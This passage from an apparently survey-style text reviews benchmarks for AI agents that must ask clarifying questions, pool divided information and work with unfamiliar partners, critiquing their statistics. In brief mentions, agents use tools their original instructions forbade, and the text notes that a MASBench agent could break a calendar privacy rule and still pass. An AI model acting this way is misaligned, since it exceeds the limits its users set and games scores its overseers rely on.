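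If there is no penalty for questions, the system that always asks scores highest. With a penalty of 0.1 points per question, it scores almost the same as the selective system, and at 0.3 it scores lower than the system that never asks. The results also depend on how many requests are ambiguous. If only 20 of the 200 are, the scores with a 0.1-point penalty are 190 for never asking, 180 for always asking and 194.6 for asking selectively. A test in which half the requests are ambiguous therefore favours systems that ask more than most users would want.

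The 50 right guesses are not evidence that the first system detected the ambiguity. Its score could reach 100 percent if the earlier call, at 10:00, were always the intended one and the system always chose it. A tester can prevent this by running each ambiguous request twice, with a different intended call each time.

Whether a question is worth asking depends on the chance p that a guess would be right, the cost c of the question and the penalty w for booking a wrong meeting. Asking earns 1 − c, while guessing earns p − (1 − p)w on average, so asking is better when

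c < (1 − p)(1 + w)

If an instruction has two equally likely readings and there is no penalty for a wrong meeting, asking a clarifying question is worth up to half the value of a correct meeting. If a wrong meeting does as much harm as a correct one does good, asking is worth up to the full value of a correct meeting.

The number of questions an agent asks is also a poor measure of their quality. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users. Of the 609 questions it classified, only 24 percent concerned a requirement the user had left out, while 53 percent concerned one the user had already stated. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to choose its questions on software tasks matched GPT-5's success rate of 36.8 percent while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Further questions often brought no improvement or made the results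 worse.

### How often single agents ask

In Gaia2's Ambiguity scenarios, GPT-5 (high) succeeded in 51.9 percent of runs and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.2 percent, or 27.3 percent with extended thinking. Nine of the 14 model settings that Froger and colleagues tested scored below 20 percent, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 18.1 percent and Kimi-K2 at 8.3 percent. Unlike in the Time scenarios, GPT-5 scored higher with more reasoning, rising from 20.6 percent at the minimal setting to 39.6 percent at low and 51.9 percent at high.

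The scenarios mix ambiguous, contradictory and impossible requests, and a single score can't show which of these an agent handles badly. The published results also don't include clear versions of the same scenarios, so they can't directly show whether an agent asks questions only when it needs to. GPT-5 probably didn't ask questions all the time, since it did well on Execution, where stopping to ask an unnecessary question would usually leave required actions undone.

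Huang and colleagues tested five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each in four scaffolds. They wrote six altered versions of each of 48 computer tasks, making the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or absent. In a file-counting task, an ambiguous goal asks for "a suitable summary" instead of a line count. They ran each model in each scaffold three times on every version, including the original, for a total of 20,160 runs. An agent succeeded only if it finished the original task and obeyed the original constraints.

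| Version | Finished (%) | Obeyed constraints (%) | Success (%) | Estimated success with answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
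| Constraint missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that rightly stopped to ask counted as a failure. The last column corrects for this by replacing every run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and scaffold on the clear version. This correction is probably generous, because it assumes that each question would have recovered all the missing information. Estimated success is still below half the clear score in every row, mainly because agents seldom asked. Averaged over the six altered versions, they asked in 26.6 percent of runs in a scaffold called NullClaw and in 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three. NullClaw was 2.3 points behind the Codex scaffold in observed success but 6.4 points ahead after the correction.

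The zero for missing constraints means only that the agents finished as many tasks as before. In doing so, they used tools that the original instruction had forbidden. Because they never received that rule, using the tools was a mistake only where the environment gave them reason to suspect a restriction.

Newer models ask for clarification more often than older ones, but still infrequently. On the information tasks in *PersonaCUABench*, where users left out the most, GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0 percent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 percent, while no other model exceeded 5 percent. When a question targeted an omitted requirement, the agent then met that requirement in only 10 of 33 cases (30 percent), compared with 61 percent when it received the original request. The simulated users caused part of this gap by limiting what agents could learn by asking.

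A model may also notice an ambiguity without mentioning it, as *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports on a set of 425 clear and 575 ambiguous questions. Instructions about when to ask also make a large difference. In *Ambig-DS* (2026), which tests data-analysis agents, a more permissive asking policy made agents ask about more of the ambiguous tasks, but also about many clear ones. Under a cautious policy, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked on 94 percent of tasks with an ambiguous target and on none of the clear ones, while GPT-5.4 never asked when the task left out the measure of success. An agent's asking rate on one kind of gap therefore predicts little about its rate on another.

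### When the agent that needs to ask is part of a team

Suppose the person who wants the meeting writes only to the first assistant, which forwards the request. The fourth assistant finds two client calls on its calendar for Thursday and can't tell which one the requester means. It can't contact the requester directly, but it could send a question back through the first assistant or check whether a teammate knows. If it guesses and reports "free until the client call at 15:00", the other assistants receive the guess as a fact.

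*MAC* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tested which agents in a team should ask the user clarifying questions. A supervisor agent passed requests from a simulated user to five specialist agents, which handled restaurants, hotels, trains, attractions and taxis. The supervisor could ask general questions, such as the number of guests, and the specialists could ask about details, such as the type of food. All agents used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the team attempted 1,000 dialogues five times.

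| Who may ask the user | Mean success (%) | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 53.7 | 6.53 |
| Specialists | 54.9 | 5.53 |
| Supervisor | 55.5 | 5.11 |
| Both | 58.4 | 4.86 |

The gain of 4.7 points when both the supervisor and the specialists could ask questions is large compared with the variation between runs. The gains when only the specialists or only the supervisor could ask are each less than twice their standard error, so they may be due to chance. The paper's abstract gives a larger improvement, from 54.5 to 62.3 percent, because it compares the best of five runs. The requests omitted details as ordinary users do, but the experiment did not include clear versions of the same requests, so it does not show how many questions were unnecessary.

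Agents can also ask each other questions. In *AgentAsk*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 824 logs of multi-agent systems and sorted the errors that arose when one agent passed a message to another. Corrupted information, such as a wrong intermediate result, made up 36.8 percent of these errors. Missing details accounted for 29.1 percent, and confusion about what a name or pronoun referred to for 27.3 percent. In the remaining 6.8 percent, the receiving agent was unsuited to the job.

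Lin and colleagues then trained a small model, based on Qwen3-4B, to read every message between agents and decide whether to ask a question, and if so, whom and what to ask. They first trained it to imitate a stronger model, then used rewards that favoured correct final answers and discouraged repeated questions. They added it to four existing multi-agent systems, whose agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and tested the systems on five benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and short programs.

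The small model raised average accuracy by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the system. When GPT-5 asked the questions instead, the gain was 4.4 to 4.7 points, which is where the "up to 4.69%" in the paper's abstract comes from. On school mathematics, the small model raised one system's accuracy from 93.3 to 94.9 percent and added 8 percent to the running time and 4.9 percent to the cost. GPT-5 raised accuracy to 95.1 percent but added 29 percent to the running time and 34 percent to the cost.

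Lin and colleagues used ordinary benchmark questions without removing any details, so these results do not show that teams handle ambiguous instructions better when their members can ask questions. Part of the gain may come from having another model check each message, which would catch a wrong calculation whether or not anything was unclear. Comparing the teams with a checker that can correct messages but not ask questions would separate the two effects. The paper also reports that one question resolved 82.5 percent of missing details, but it counts one as resolved when the model sees no need to ask again, which doesn't prove that the answer was right.

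Teams of agents can complete more tasks when some requests for help are rejected. In *Ask on Demand* (2026), three agents worked on the same task in separate copies of the environment and could request help drawn from each other's records. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 120 tasks involving everyday apps, the team completed 53.9 percent without communication, 56.7 percent when the system granted every request, and 62.8 percent when a small trained model rejected requests that seemed unlikely to help. The instructions were again complete, and each agent could have found the information itself.

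Very little is known about how teams cope with ambiguity. None of these team experiments compares matched clear and ambiguous instructions, counts unnecessary questions and follows a wrong guess from one agent to the next. A test of the meeting team could do all three by using three versions of each request. In the first, the call is named, so the assistant should book the meeting. In the second, a teammate's messages identify the call, so the assistant should ask the teammate. In the third, only the requester knows which call is meant, so the assistant should ask the requester. The tester would also vary which assistant encounters the ambiguity and which can contact the requester, and record how many team members repeat a guess as fact.

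The score should count every question the requester receives. If the team loses 0.1 points per question and all five assistants separately ask which call is meant, it loses 0.5 points and does no better than if it had guessed between the two calls.

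## Tests with information divided among the agents

When an agent lacks a detail, a teammate often has it, so the team does not need to ask the requester. To test whether a team combines such details, a tester has to control what each agent knows. Dividing the information also makes the agents depend on each other's messages, which is often unnecessary in tasks borrowed from single-agent benchmarks.

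### How to divide a task

The tester takes a problem with a known answer, splits the facts among the agents and gives them a way to communicate. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), two agents receive copies of the same maze, each with a random half of its cells hidden. Together, the copies show the whole maze, and the agents must agree on every move.

| Check | In the meeting example | What it rules out |
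|---|---|---|
| A program solves the task from all the facts | It finds a common slot in the five calendars | An impossible task |
| A model answers without the facts | It names a slot without seeing a calendar | A remembered answer or a lucky default |
| Each agent answers alone, without messages | Each assistant names a slot from its own calendar | A share that is enough by itself |
| One agent receives all the facts | It reads all five calendars and names a slot | A task too hard for the model even without teammates |

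Researchers should report the check without messages as a rate, because an agent's share of the information can be enough to answer correctly by luck. For example, suppose two agents each hold half of a list of random numbers and must name the largest number in the list. If each names the largest number it holds, half of the agents will be right without communicating.

The agent with all the facts is an upper bound for the team. If it succeeds on 90 percent of instances and the team succeeds on 45 percent, dividing the information halves the success rate. In this comparison, full information is the baseline condition and dividing it is the perturbation.

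Chu and colleagues used a language model to check the question-answering tasks in MASBench, which divide evidence between two agents. Each question had to be unanswerable without the texts, answerable from the key sentences, and unanswerable from the rest of the texts. These checks catch remembered answers, missing evidence and shortcuts. But they test the evidence as a whole, so a question that one agent could answer from its own half might still pass.

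Social psychologists have long given people similar tasks, called hidden profiles. Group members share some facts and hold others alone, and they can identify the right choice only by combining what they know. According to a 2012 meta-analysis that *Consilience* (2026) summarises, groups talked much more about shared facts than about facts only one member had, and they found the right answer less often than groups in which every member had all the facts. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapts such tasks for language models in HiddenBench, a set of 65 decisions in areas such as healthcare and organisational planning.

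### Silo-Bench: numbers divided among up to 100 agents

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides generators for 30 tasks in which every agent holds an equal share of the data. For the simplest task, the generator draws N × k random integers, records the largest and gives k integers to each of N agents. Every agent must then submit the largest integer in the whole set. The tasks form three levels of ten, according to how much communication an efficient solution needs.

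| Level | Example | Efficient communication |
|---|---|---|
| I | Find the largest number | Each agent sends one result to a collector, so messages grow in proportion to N |
| II | Compute running totals along a sequence | Each agent passes a result to the next, which takes N − 1 messages |
| III | Sort all the numbers | Any agent may need data from any other, so communication grows between N log N and N² |

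The teams had 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 agents and communicated by direct message, by broadcast or through shared files. With 30 tasks and three models, this makes 30 × 6 × 3 × 3 = 1,620 experiments, so each combination ran only once. Each of the 54 configurations of model, team size and protocol was tested on 30 tasks, so its success rate has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points. The benchmark covers many task families but has very few instances of each.

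Averaged over all team sizes and protocols, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded in 36.9 percent of cases, GPT-OSS-120B in 16.9 percent and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B in 8.2 percent. All three are open models from 2025. Liu and colleagues left out commercial models, partly because of the cost. DeepSeek did best with broadcasts (40.4 percent), whereas GPT-OSS did best with direct messages (20.3 percent).

Liu and colleagues count an instance as successful only if every agent submits the right answer, but their percentages seem to show the share of agents that are right. On one task with shared files, DeepSeek averaged 99 percent across six team sizes with one run each, which would be impossible if each run scored either 0 or 100 percent.

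#### Near misses and missing information

On Level I, DeepSeek had a success rate of 62.0 percent and a partial correctness score of 88.0 percent. Partial correctness at this level is the percentage of agents whose answer is within a set tolerance of the right one. Liu and colleagues interpret the 26-point gap as a sign that agents collect nearly all the information but fail to combine it. A near miss does not establish this, because an agent that averages only 90 of 100 shares of the data will usually still come close to the true average.

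The 88.0 percent may also be too high, because DeepSeek's partial correctness averages 58.5 percent across the three levels, but the paper gives an overall figure of 47.1 percent. Even if it is too high, near misses were common, since the other two models have similar gaps on Level I, of 29 and 24 points.

Liu and colleagues classified the failures in the logs of about 300 runs, some of which failed in several ways. In 37.2 percent of the runs, an agent submitted its answer before hearing from enough teammates. In 29.9 percent, the agents submitted different answers, and in 28.6 percent, an agent received all the data but calculated the answer incorrectly. Failing to collect the information was therefore at least as common as failing to combine it. One agent in a team of 100 submitted an answer after hearing from only 28 others, although every agent had been told in its prompt that none of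 them had enough information alone.

Results also differed widely between tasks with the same communication needs. DeepSeek averaged 93.3 percent on finding the largest number and 6.1 percent on a checksum that combines all the numbers bit by bit. Both tasks need one partial result from each agent. But leaving out one agent's share almost always changes the checksum, while an agent that has seen half of the numbers has an even chance of having seen the largest. The agents also had to calculate without running code, since they could only communicate, wait and submit. DeepSeek never succeeded on five of the ten Level III tasks, including matrix multiplication.

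#### Larger teams also had more data

The informed agent in this table received all the data and answered alone. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Team size | Level I, informed agent | Level I, team | Level III, informed agent | Level III, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7 | 82.0 | 80.0 | 41.0 |
| 5 | 93.3 | 65.0 | 73.3 | 22.0 |
| 10 | 76.7 | 51.3 | 60.0 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 63.3 | 48.0 | 43.3 | 7.0 |
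| 50 | 33.3 | 18.0 | 26.7 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

By these figures, teams of two succeeded 15 percent less often than the informed agent on Level I and 49 percent less often on Level III. Teams of 50 succeeded 46 percent less often on Level I and never succeeded on Level III.

On Level I, the team's success rate fell from 82 percent with two agents to 10 percent with 100, but much of this drop came from the increase in data. Each agent's share stayed the same size, so the informed agent had to process 50 times as much data for the team of 100 as for the team of two, and its success rate fell from 96.7 to 20.0 percent. The team of two succeeded about 85 percent as often as the informed agent. At that ratio, the team of 100 would have scored 17 percent instead of 10. A tester could isolate the effect of team size by dividing one fixed set of numbers among 2, 5 or 10 agents.

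The published figures are also inconsistent. The paper attributes this comparison to GPT-OSS-120B, but the team scores in the comparison average 45.7 percent on Level I, while the overall results list 27.4 percent for the same model on that level. With the overall results, a team of two loses 61 percent of the informed agent's successes across all three levels, instead of 31 percent. Larger teams then lose between 56 and 83 percent, and the loss no longer grows steadily with team size. Dividing the information greatly reduces success in both versions, but the exact size of the reduction is uncertain.

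In another test with DeepSeek and direct messages, adding a round for the agents to agree on a plan raised success on Level III from 11.5 to 17.8 percent. With so few runs, this gain could be partly due to chance.

### MASBench: memory and rules for messages

MASBench, published in October 2026, has fewer kinds of task than Silo-Bench but many more instances of each. It contains 300 questions with evidence divided between two agents, 200 meetings to schedule among five agents, and 100 maps for a grid game with four to eight agents.

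For the meeting task, a program fills five people's calendars for five days with sleep, meals and random appointments, then lists every 20-minute slot when all five are free. It adds appointments until four or five of these slots remain in an easy instance and two or three in a hard one. The agents are not allowed to publish their whole calendars, and they succeed if they announce one of the remaining slots.

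Chu and colleagues tested four versions of the negotiation, giving the agents increasing amounts of structure. In the first, free negotiation, each agent worked from its own calendar and the recent conversation. The second also preserved the state of the negotiation between rounds. The third, structured memory, added a prepared list of free times and a record of proposed and rejected slots. The fourth used message rules to divide the negotiation into a broad search, proposals and a vote. The table shows the percentage of meetings scheduled successfully.

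| Model | Free negotiation | Memory between rounds | Structured memory | Structured memory and message rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 1 | 2 | 2 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 17 | 27 | 36.5 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5 | 36.5 | 38 | 63 |
| Qwen-Plus | 13.5 | 39.5 | 40 | 63.5 |

For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, structured memory and message rules together raised success from 17 to 62.5 percent, far more than chance could explain with 200 instances. DeepSeek and Qwen gained almost nothing from the prepared list of free times once they had memory of earlier rounds. Gemini gained about as much from the list as from memory. GPT-5-nano improved only with message rules.

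For one set of calendars, members negotiating freely kept proposing a slot that one of them could not accept. With structured memory, four members voted for Day 4 at 08:00, which suited everyone. The fifth replied with the time but did not write "yes", so the leader treated the vote as incomplete and the team announced no meeting. With message rules, all five voted in a fixed format and finished in the third round.

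These were small or cheap models, and a stronger model might need less help to count such a reply as agreement. But for these models, the scaffold mattered more than the choice among the best three, which scored within one point of each other with all the structure in place. The scaffold also determines whether a robustness test can work, because if a team schedules only 1 percent of meetings, its score can hardly fall when its calendar tool fails.

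Message rules helped less with the divided questions, raising scores by 0.8 to 7.4 points out of 100. In one example, two agents had to decide which of two writers had won more awards. The first agent found no awards for one writer in its texts and immediately named the other. Its partner's texts listed four awards for the writer it had ruled out, enough to change the answer. Under the message rules, the first agent asked its partner about the awards and answered correctly. The published rules require the first message to contain a question, so higher scores may result from agents following this rule rather than noticing what information they lack.

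In the grid game, agents gather wood, sand and stone and carry them to warehouses, but each sees only the area around itself. With memory but no communication, GPT-5-nano scored 50.7 out of 100. The best form of communication raised this to 60.7, and the other models gained between 5 and 10 points. The agents could therefore earn most of their score without sharing information, so losing every message would reduce it far less than it would reduce the score of a team scheduling a meeting. Chu and colleagues ran each map five times but kept only the averages, so the variation between runs is unknown.

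Shared information can also go out of date. In one game, an agent could see that a warehouse had no room for sand, but a teammate's earlier messages had reported space for four units. The agent trusted the messages and assumed that its own display was out of date, so it tried to deposit the sand, and the deposit failed.

### Joint decisions and the limits of the upper bound

The meeting results in MASBench compare teams only with other teams, so they do not show how many of the remaining failures would disappear if one agent could read all five calendars. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes such a comparison on 180 tasks, with 60 in each of three settings.

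In the first setting, two agents plan a menu for two guests. Each agent knows roughly half of the ingredients and one guest's ratings of the dishes. The second setting replaces the ratings with incomplete descriptions of both guests, including details such as allergies and health goals. In the third, three agents assign tasks among themselves. Each knows its own resources and sees part of a shared budget, and one agent acts as leader and makes the final decision. A program uses the complete facts to compute the best possible decision, and a team's score is its result as a percentage of the best possible result. A decision that uses more resources than are available scores zero.

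On menus with numerical ratings, a team of GPT-5.1 agents scored 95.6, and a single GPT-5.1 agent with all the information scored 96.7. For GPT-4.1-mini, the team scored 12.1 and the single agent scored 94.6. Without the single-agent score, a tester might have concluded that GPT-4.1-mini could not plan a menu, when almost all of the team's lost points came from dividing the information among the agents and requiring them to agree.

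In task allocation, Wang and colleagues also tested teams in which every agent had all the information. The table shows scores without calculation tools.

| Model | Team, divided information | One agent, all information | Team, all information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

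GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1-mini did better as teams with divided information than as single agents with all the facts, so a single informed agent's performance is not always an upper bound on a team's. In one failed case, the single agent calculated that a plan needed seven hours from someone who had six, noted the problem and submitted the plan anyway. In the team, each agent checked proposals against its own limits and rejected those that exceeded them.

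Including a team with full information separates the effect of teamwork from the effect of dividing the information, which the usual comparison combines. With full information, GLM-4.7 scored 21.0 points higher as a team than as a single agent, but dividing the information lowered the team's score by 19.4 points. If only the divided team were compared with the single agent, dividing the information would appear harmless. DeepSeek gained 8.0 points from teamwork and lost 34.3 when the information was divided.

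Some of the gain from discussion may come from extra attempts, because the single agent answered once while the team had up to six rounds. A tester could check this by letting the single agent revise its answer the same number of times.

Giving the agents an optimisation program raised DeepSeek's team score in task allocation from 53.5 to 80.6 but lowered GPT-5.1's from 80.3 to 76.1. The program's last proposals to the GPT-5.1 team would have scored 96.7 on average, but the team never adopted one unchanged.

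Wang and colleagues warn that their results depend on one fixed scaffold and may change with the prompts and tools. They tested a limited set of models, all from 2025, with internal reasoning switched off. Each team consisted of copies of a single model, and they did not extensively test other team compositions, longer discussions or human groups.

### Do puzzles predict ordinary work?

Puzzles are practical because a program can generate new instances and score the answers without a person or a language model as judge. Chu and colleagues point out that language-model judges can favour longer answers and that their verdicts change with the judge's version. Puzzles also let testers relate failures to known communication needs. *AgentsNet* (2025) uses five standard problems from distributed computing, such as choosing a leader or reaching consensus, with up to 100 agents. Agents that cannot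 agree on a single number would be risky to trust with a decision that requires the same kind of agreement.

But a high score on such a puzzle is weaker evidence that agents can handle ordinary work. An agent in Silo-Bench doesn't have to work out which of its numbers matter, because they all do, whereas an assistant with a year of email has to recognise which message a colleague needs, and the colleague may not know that the message exists. Poor choices can be hard to recover from. In *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026), teams recovered more easily from noisy messages than from inaccurate or irrelevant ones.

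The menu tasks show that the form of the information can greatly affect scores. When written descriptions replaced numerical ratings, GPT-5.1's team score fell from 95.6 to 56.0, while the score of a single informed agent fell only from 96.7 to 90.7, so most of the team's loss arose when two agents had to combine partial descriptions. DeepSeek's team score fell less, from 88.4 to 78.5. A tester who compared the two models using only the numerical menus would have chosen GPT-5.1, which did worse than DeepSeek with written descriptions.

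Agents at work must also keep some information private. *PAC-BENCH* (2026) gives agents private memories and rules about what they may reveal, such as not disclosing another company's meeting schedule, and reports that these limits substantially impair collaboration. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) has 160 scenarios from eight industry sectors, in which three to five agents can write to everyone or to one person. It scores them on protecting privacy, sharing useful facts and asking for missing ones. MASBench forbids agents to publish their whole calendar, but its success score depends only on the slot they announce, so an agent could break the rule and still pass.

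Agents may also have to find out which teammates are reliable. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model chose which of two helpers would answer each of 50 arithmetic questions. One helper was right 60 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. Neither could tell the model which of them was more reliable, so it had to learn this from experience. Models including GPT-5 often settled on one helper within a few rounds and sometimes kept using the worse one.

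Realistic tasks can also be scored exactly. A tester could place appointments in ordinary emails, add irrelevant messages and still use a program to check the final slot. To test privacy, the tester could give one appointment an unusual name and search the agents' messages for it, although this would miss a paraphrase. Running the same teams on the original calendars and on the emails would show whether the two versions rank them in the same order. Silo-Bench, MASBench and the menu study do not test whether their rankings hold for ordinary office work, so their scores are best used to find weaknesses in a team, alongside a separate test on the work the team will do.

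## Tests with different team sizes and unfamiliar partners

Most of the teams that had to pool divided information consisted of copies of one model, and copies tend to share habits. Suppose five copies of an assistant all write the day before the month and treat silence after a proposal as agreement. They can schedule meetings without stating either rule. If an assistant from another company joins, reads 4/5 as 5 April instead of 4 May and waits for an explicit "yes", the team may book the wrong day or never finish. Such mixed teams may become common. Froger and colleagues note that Google proposed a protocol in 2025 that lets agents from different systems work together.

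### Self-play and cross-play

Self-play tests use teams made up of copies of one system, while cross-play tests combine different systems. Suppose two scheduling systems each book 90 of 100 meetings in self-play but only 40 when paired with each other.

| | Partner A | Partner B |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 40 |
| System B | 40 | 90 |

The average score is 90 in self-play and 40 in cross-play. Both systems can read calendars and negotiate, so the 50-point gap must come from how they work together. If B had booked only 40 meetings with its own copies, a cross-play score of 40 might mean only that B is weak. A cross-play result is therefore hard to interpret without both self-play scores.

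The gap matters more the more often the systems meet. If a share q of A's partners are copies of B and the rest are copies of A, A's expected score is 90 − 50q. A third system that books 70 meetings whatever its partner does better than A once q exceeds 40 percent, although it would rank last in a test that used only self-play.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Ten systems can form 45 mixed pairs. A team of five drawn from four models has 56 possible line-ups, or 1,024 if it matters which model fills which role. Testers usually have to choose a few partners, and the result is more informative if the developers could not adapt their system to those partners in advance.

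### Partners held out from training

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark built on this principle. Its agents are small neural networks, like those in the StarCraft tests. Each test scenario combines a game, called a substrate, with a background population of other players. Agents can train in the game without limit but never meet the background players before the test. The first version had 21 games, with two to 16 players, and about 85 scenarios.

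This design isolates the effect of new partners. It also saves work, because researchers can train many different players for an existing game instead of building new test environments, each of which takes about as much effort as designing a computer game.

Melting Pot has two main modes. In resident mode, the agents under test outnumber their unfamiliar partners, and in visitor mode, the partners outnumber them. A tester could replace one of the meeting team's five assistants with a different model to see whether an established team can absorb a newcomer, then replace four to see whether the remaining assistant can adopt other agents' conventions. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a visitor scenario in which berries ripen faster when more plants have the same colour. Four agents that prefer red berries join twelve players that plant green ones, so the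 visitors have to accept green.

Agents that did well within their own group often did poorly with strangers. Leibo and colleagues compared agents trained for their own reward with agents trained for the group's reward in a game based on the stag hunt, where cooperation is rewarded only if the partner cooperates too. With two of the learning methods, both types did about equally well in training, but the agents trained for the group's reward scored closer to random play in the test scenarios. They had only learned to cooperate, so uncooperative strangers could exploit them.

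A third mode fills every place with copies of a single trained agent, which share habits but may also all lack the same skill. In a game about chemical reactions, one population did well in training and with unfamiliar partners but badly in this mode, because some of its agents had specialised and relied on others to do the remaining tasks.

The second version grew to over 50 games and 250 scenarios. On the cooking games, the rock-paper-scissors games and capture the flag, the trained agents scored close to random play. In one cooking scenario, an agent acting at random beat all the trained agents because it stayed out of its competent partners' way. Tests of language-model teams should therefore include an idle partner for comparison. If a team does as well with an idle member as with a working one, its score does not show that the working member cooperated.

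A study can use Melting Pot's games without testing agents with strangers. *CoDreamer* (2024), which studies communication between learning agents, trains and evaluates them on the original games but leaves out the test scenarios.

Testers cannot be sure that a partner is entirely unfamiliar to a language model, because its training data may include other models' conversations. But they can keep the partners hidden from the people who write the prompts and the scaffold.

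### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest of this kind at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. Twenty-five teams each submitted an agent. All the agents ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, so the teams competed only on scaffolds. They had two months to develop their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 held-out scenarios.

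The scenarios came from five settings. Friends choose a pub that may unexpectedly be closed, merchants haggle over fruit, workers decide whether to strike, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show play games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Unlike the meeting assistants, these agents have partly conflicting interests, so a low score can result from misplaced trust as well as poor coordination.

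The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from the lowest to the highest possible score in each scenario. Only five did significantly better than the organisers' baseline agent. Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they expected it to require. Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour were each associated with a score 10 to 20 percentage points lower.

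Several entrants reported that their agents had done much better during development, and Smith and colleagues consider this a possible sign of overfitting to the public scenarios. But the held-out scenarios changed the time, place and number of players as well as the partners, so the contest results cannot show how much of the drop in performance came from unfamiliar partners. Melting Pot, by contrast, keeps the game the same and changes only the other players.

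In the final, the five leading submissions and the baseline agent played with each other. The organisers ranked them by Elo, a rating from chess that rises when an agent does better than others in direct comparisons.

| Agent | Elo on the held-out scenarios | Elo in the final |
|---|---|---|
| First-phase leader | 1588 | 1433 |
| Second | 1577 | 1538 |
| Third | 1566 | 1476 |
| Fourth | 1564 | 1561 |
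| Fifth | 1562 | 1533 |
| Baseline agent | 1477 | 1459 |

In the final, the earlier leader finished last and the agent that had been fourth won. Part of this may be chance, because the leader had been only 24 points ahead of the fourth agent, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 53 percent of comparisons. The leader's fall below the baseline agent is more surprising, because its earlier lead of 111 points corresponds to winning about 65 percent. An agent's ranking can evidently depend on its partners. However, all six finalists ran on the same model, so their partners had unfamiliar scaffolds but probably behaved similarly in many ways.

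### Apps that become agents

Gaia2's Agent2Agent scenarios allow different models to work together. They use the same simulated phone as the benchmark's other tests, but an agent takes the place of each app. The main agent can't open apps such as the calendar or contacts itself. It has to send a request to the app's agent, which uses the app's tools and reports back.

In the standard version, the main agent and the app agents run on the same model, which makes this a self-play test. As with the Noise scenarios, the published results lack a direct baseline, but the average over the five original categories can serve as a rough one. Scores are percentages of successful runs.

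| Model | Rough baseline | Agent2Agent | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.3 | 9.2 | 126% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 37.6 | 27.9 | 74% |
| GPT-5 (low) | 37.8 | 24.6 | 65% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 48.2 | 17.9 | 37% |

GPT-5 (high) had the best overall score on Gaia2 but did worse here than both Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 with less reasoning. A model's score when it works alone therefore poorly predicts its score as a team. Llama's gain is small enough that it could be due to chance, but another experiment suggests that weaker models benefit from this division of work. When Froger and colleagues replaced a larger share of the apps with agents, Llama made fewer errors per tool call and gained more from repeated attempts, but Claude's success for a given number of tokens did not improve.

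They then tested all four combinations of the two models on 160 scenarios, with three runs each. The table shows the percentage of successful runs, as reported in the paper.

| Main agent | Llama app agents | Claude app agents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.5 | 18.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.2 | 29.3 |

The text of the paper's February 2026 version reverses the table's two scores for mixed teams, giving 16.2 to the team with Llama as the main agent and 18.3 to the team with Claude in that role. If the stronger model can be used in only one role, the table favors having it run the apps, while the text favors making it the main agent. It is unclear which version is correct.

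Either way, both mixed teams were about twice as successful as the all-Llama team, so a stronger model helped whichever role it played. The average success rates were also close, at 18.9 percent in self-play and about 17.3 percent in cross-play. This gap is within the margin of error and far smaller than the 50 points in the invented example. One likely reason is that the main agent spells out each request and the app agent answers with a report, so unspoken conventions matter little. In Hayler and colleagues' lamp game, where different models did misunderstand each other, the players had only a signal with no agreed meaning.

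### Groups that vote on noisy questions

Varying the number of agents tests whether a larger group copes better with a disturbance. Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025), in *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, tested this with simple voting, in which up to 25 copies of one model answered a mathematics question separately and the most common answer was chosen. They used six small open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and four sets of questions. They disturbed the questions with random punctuation at three strengths, spelling mistakes from Wikipedia's edit history, and typing errors chosen to mislead models.

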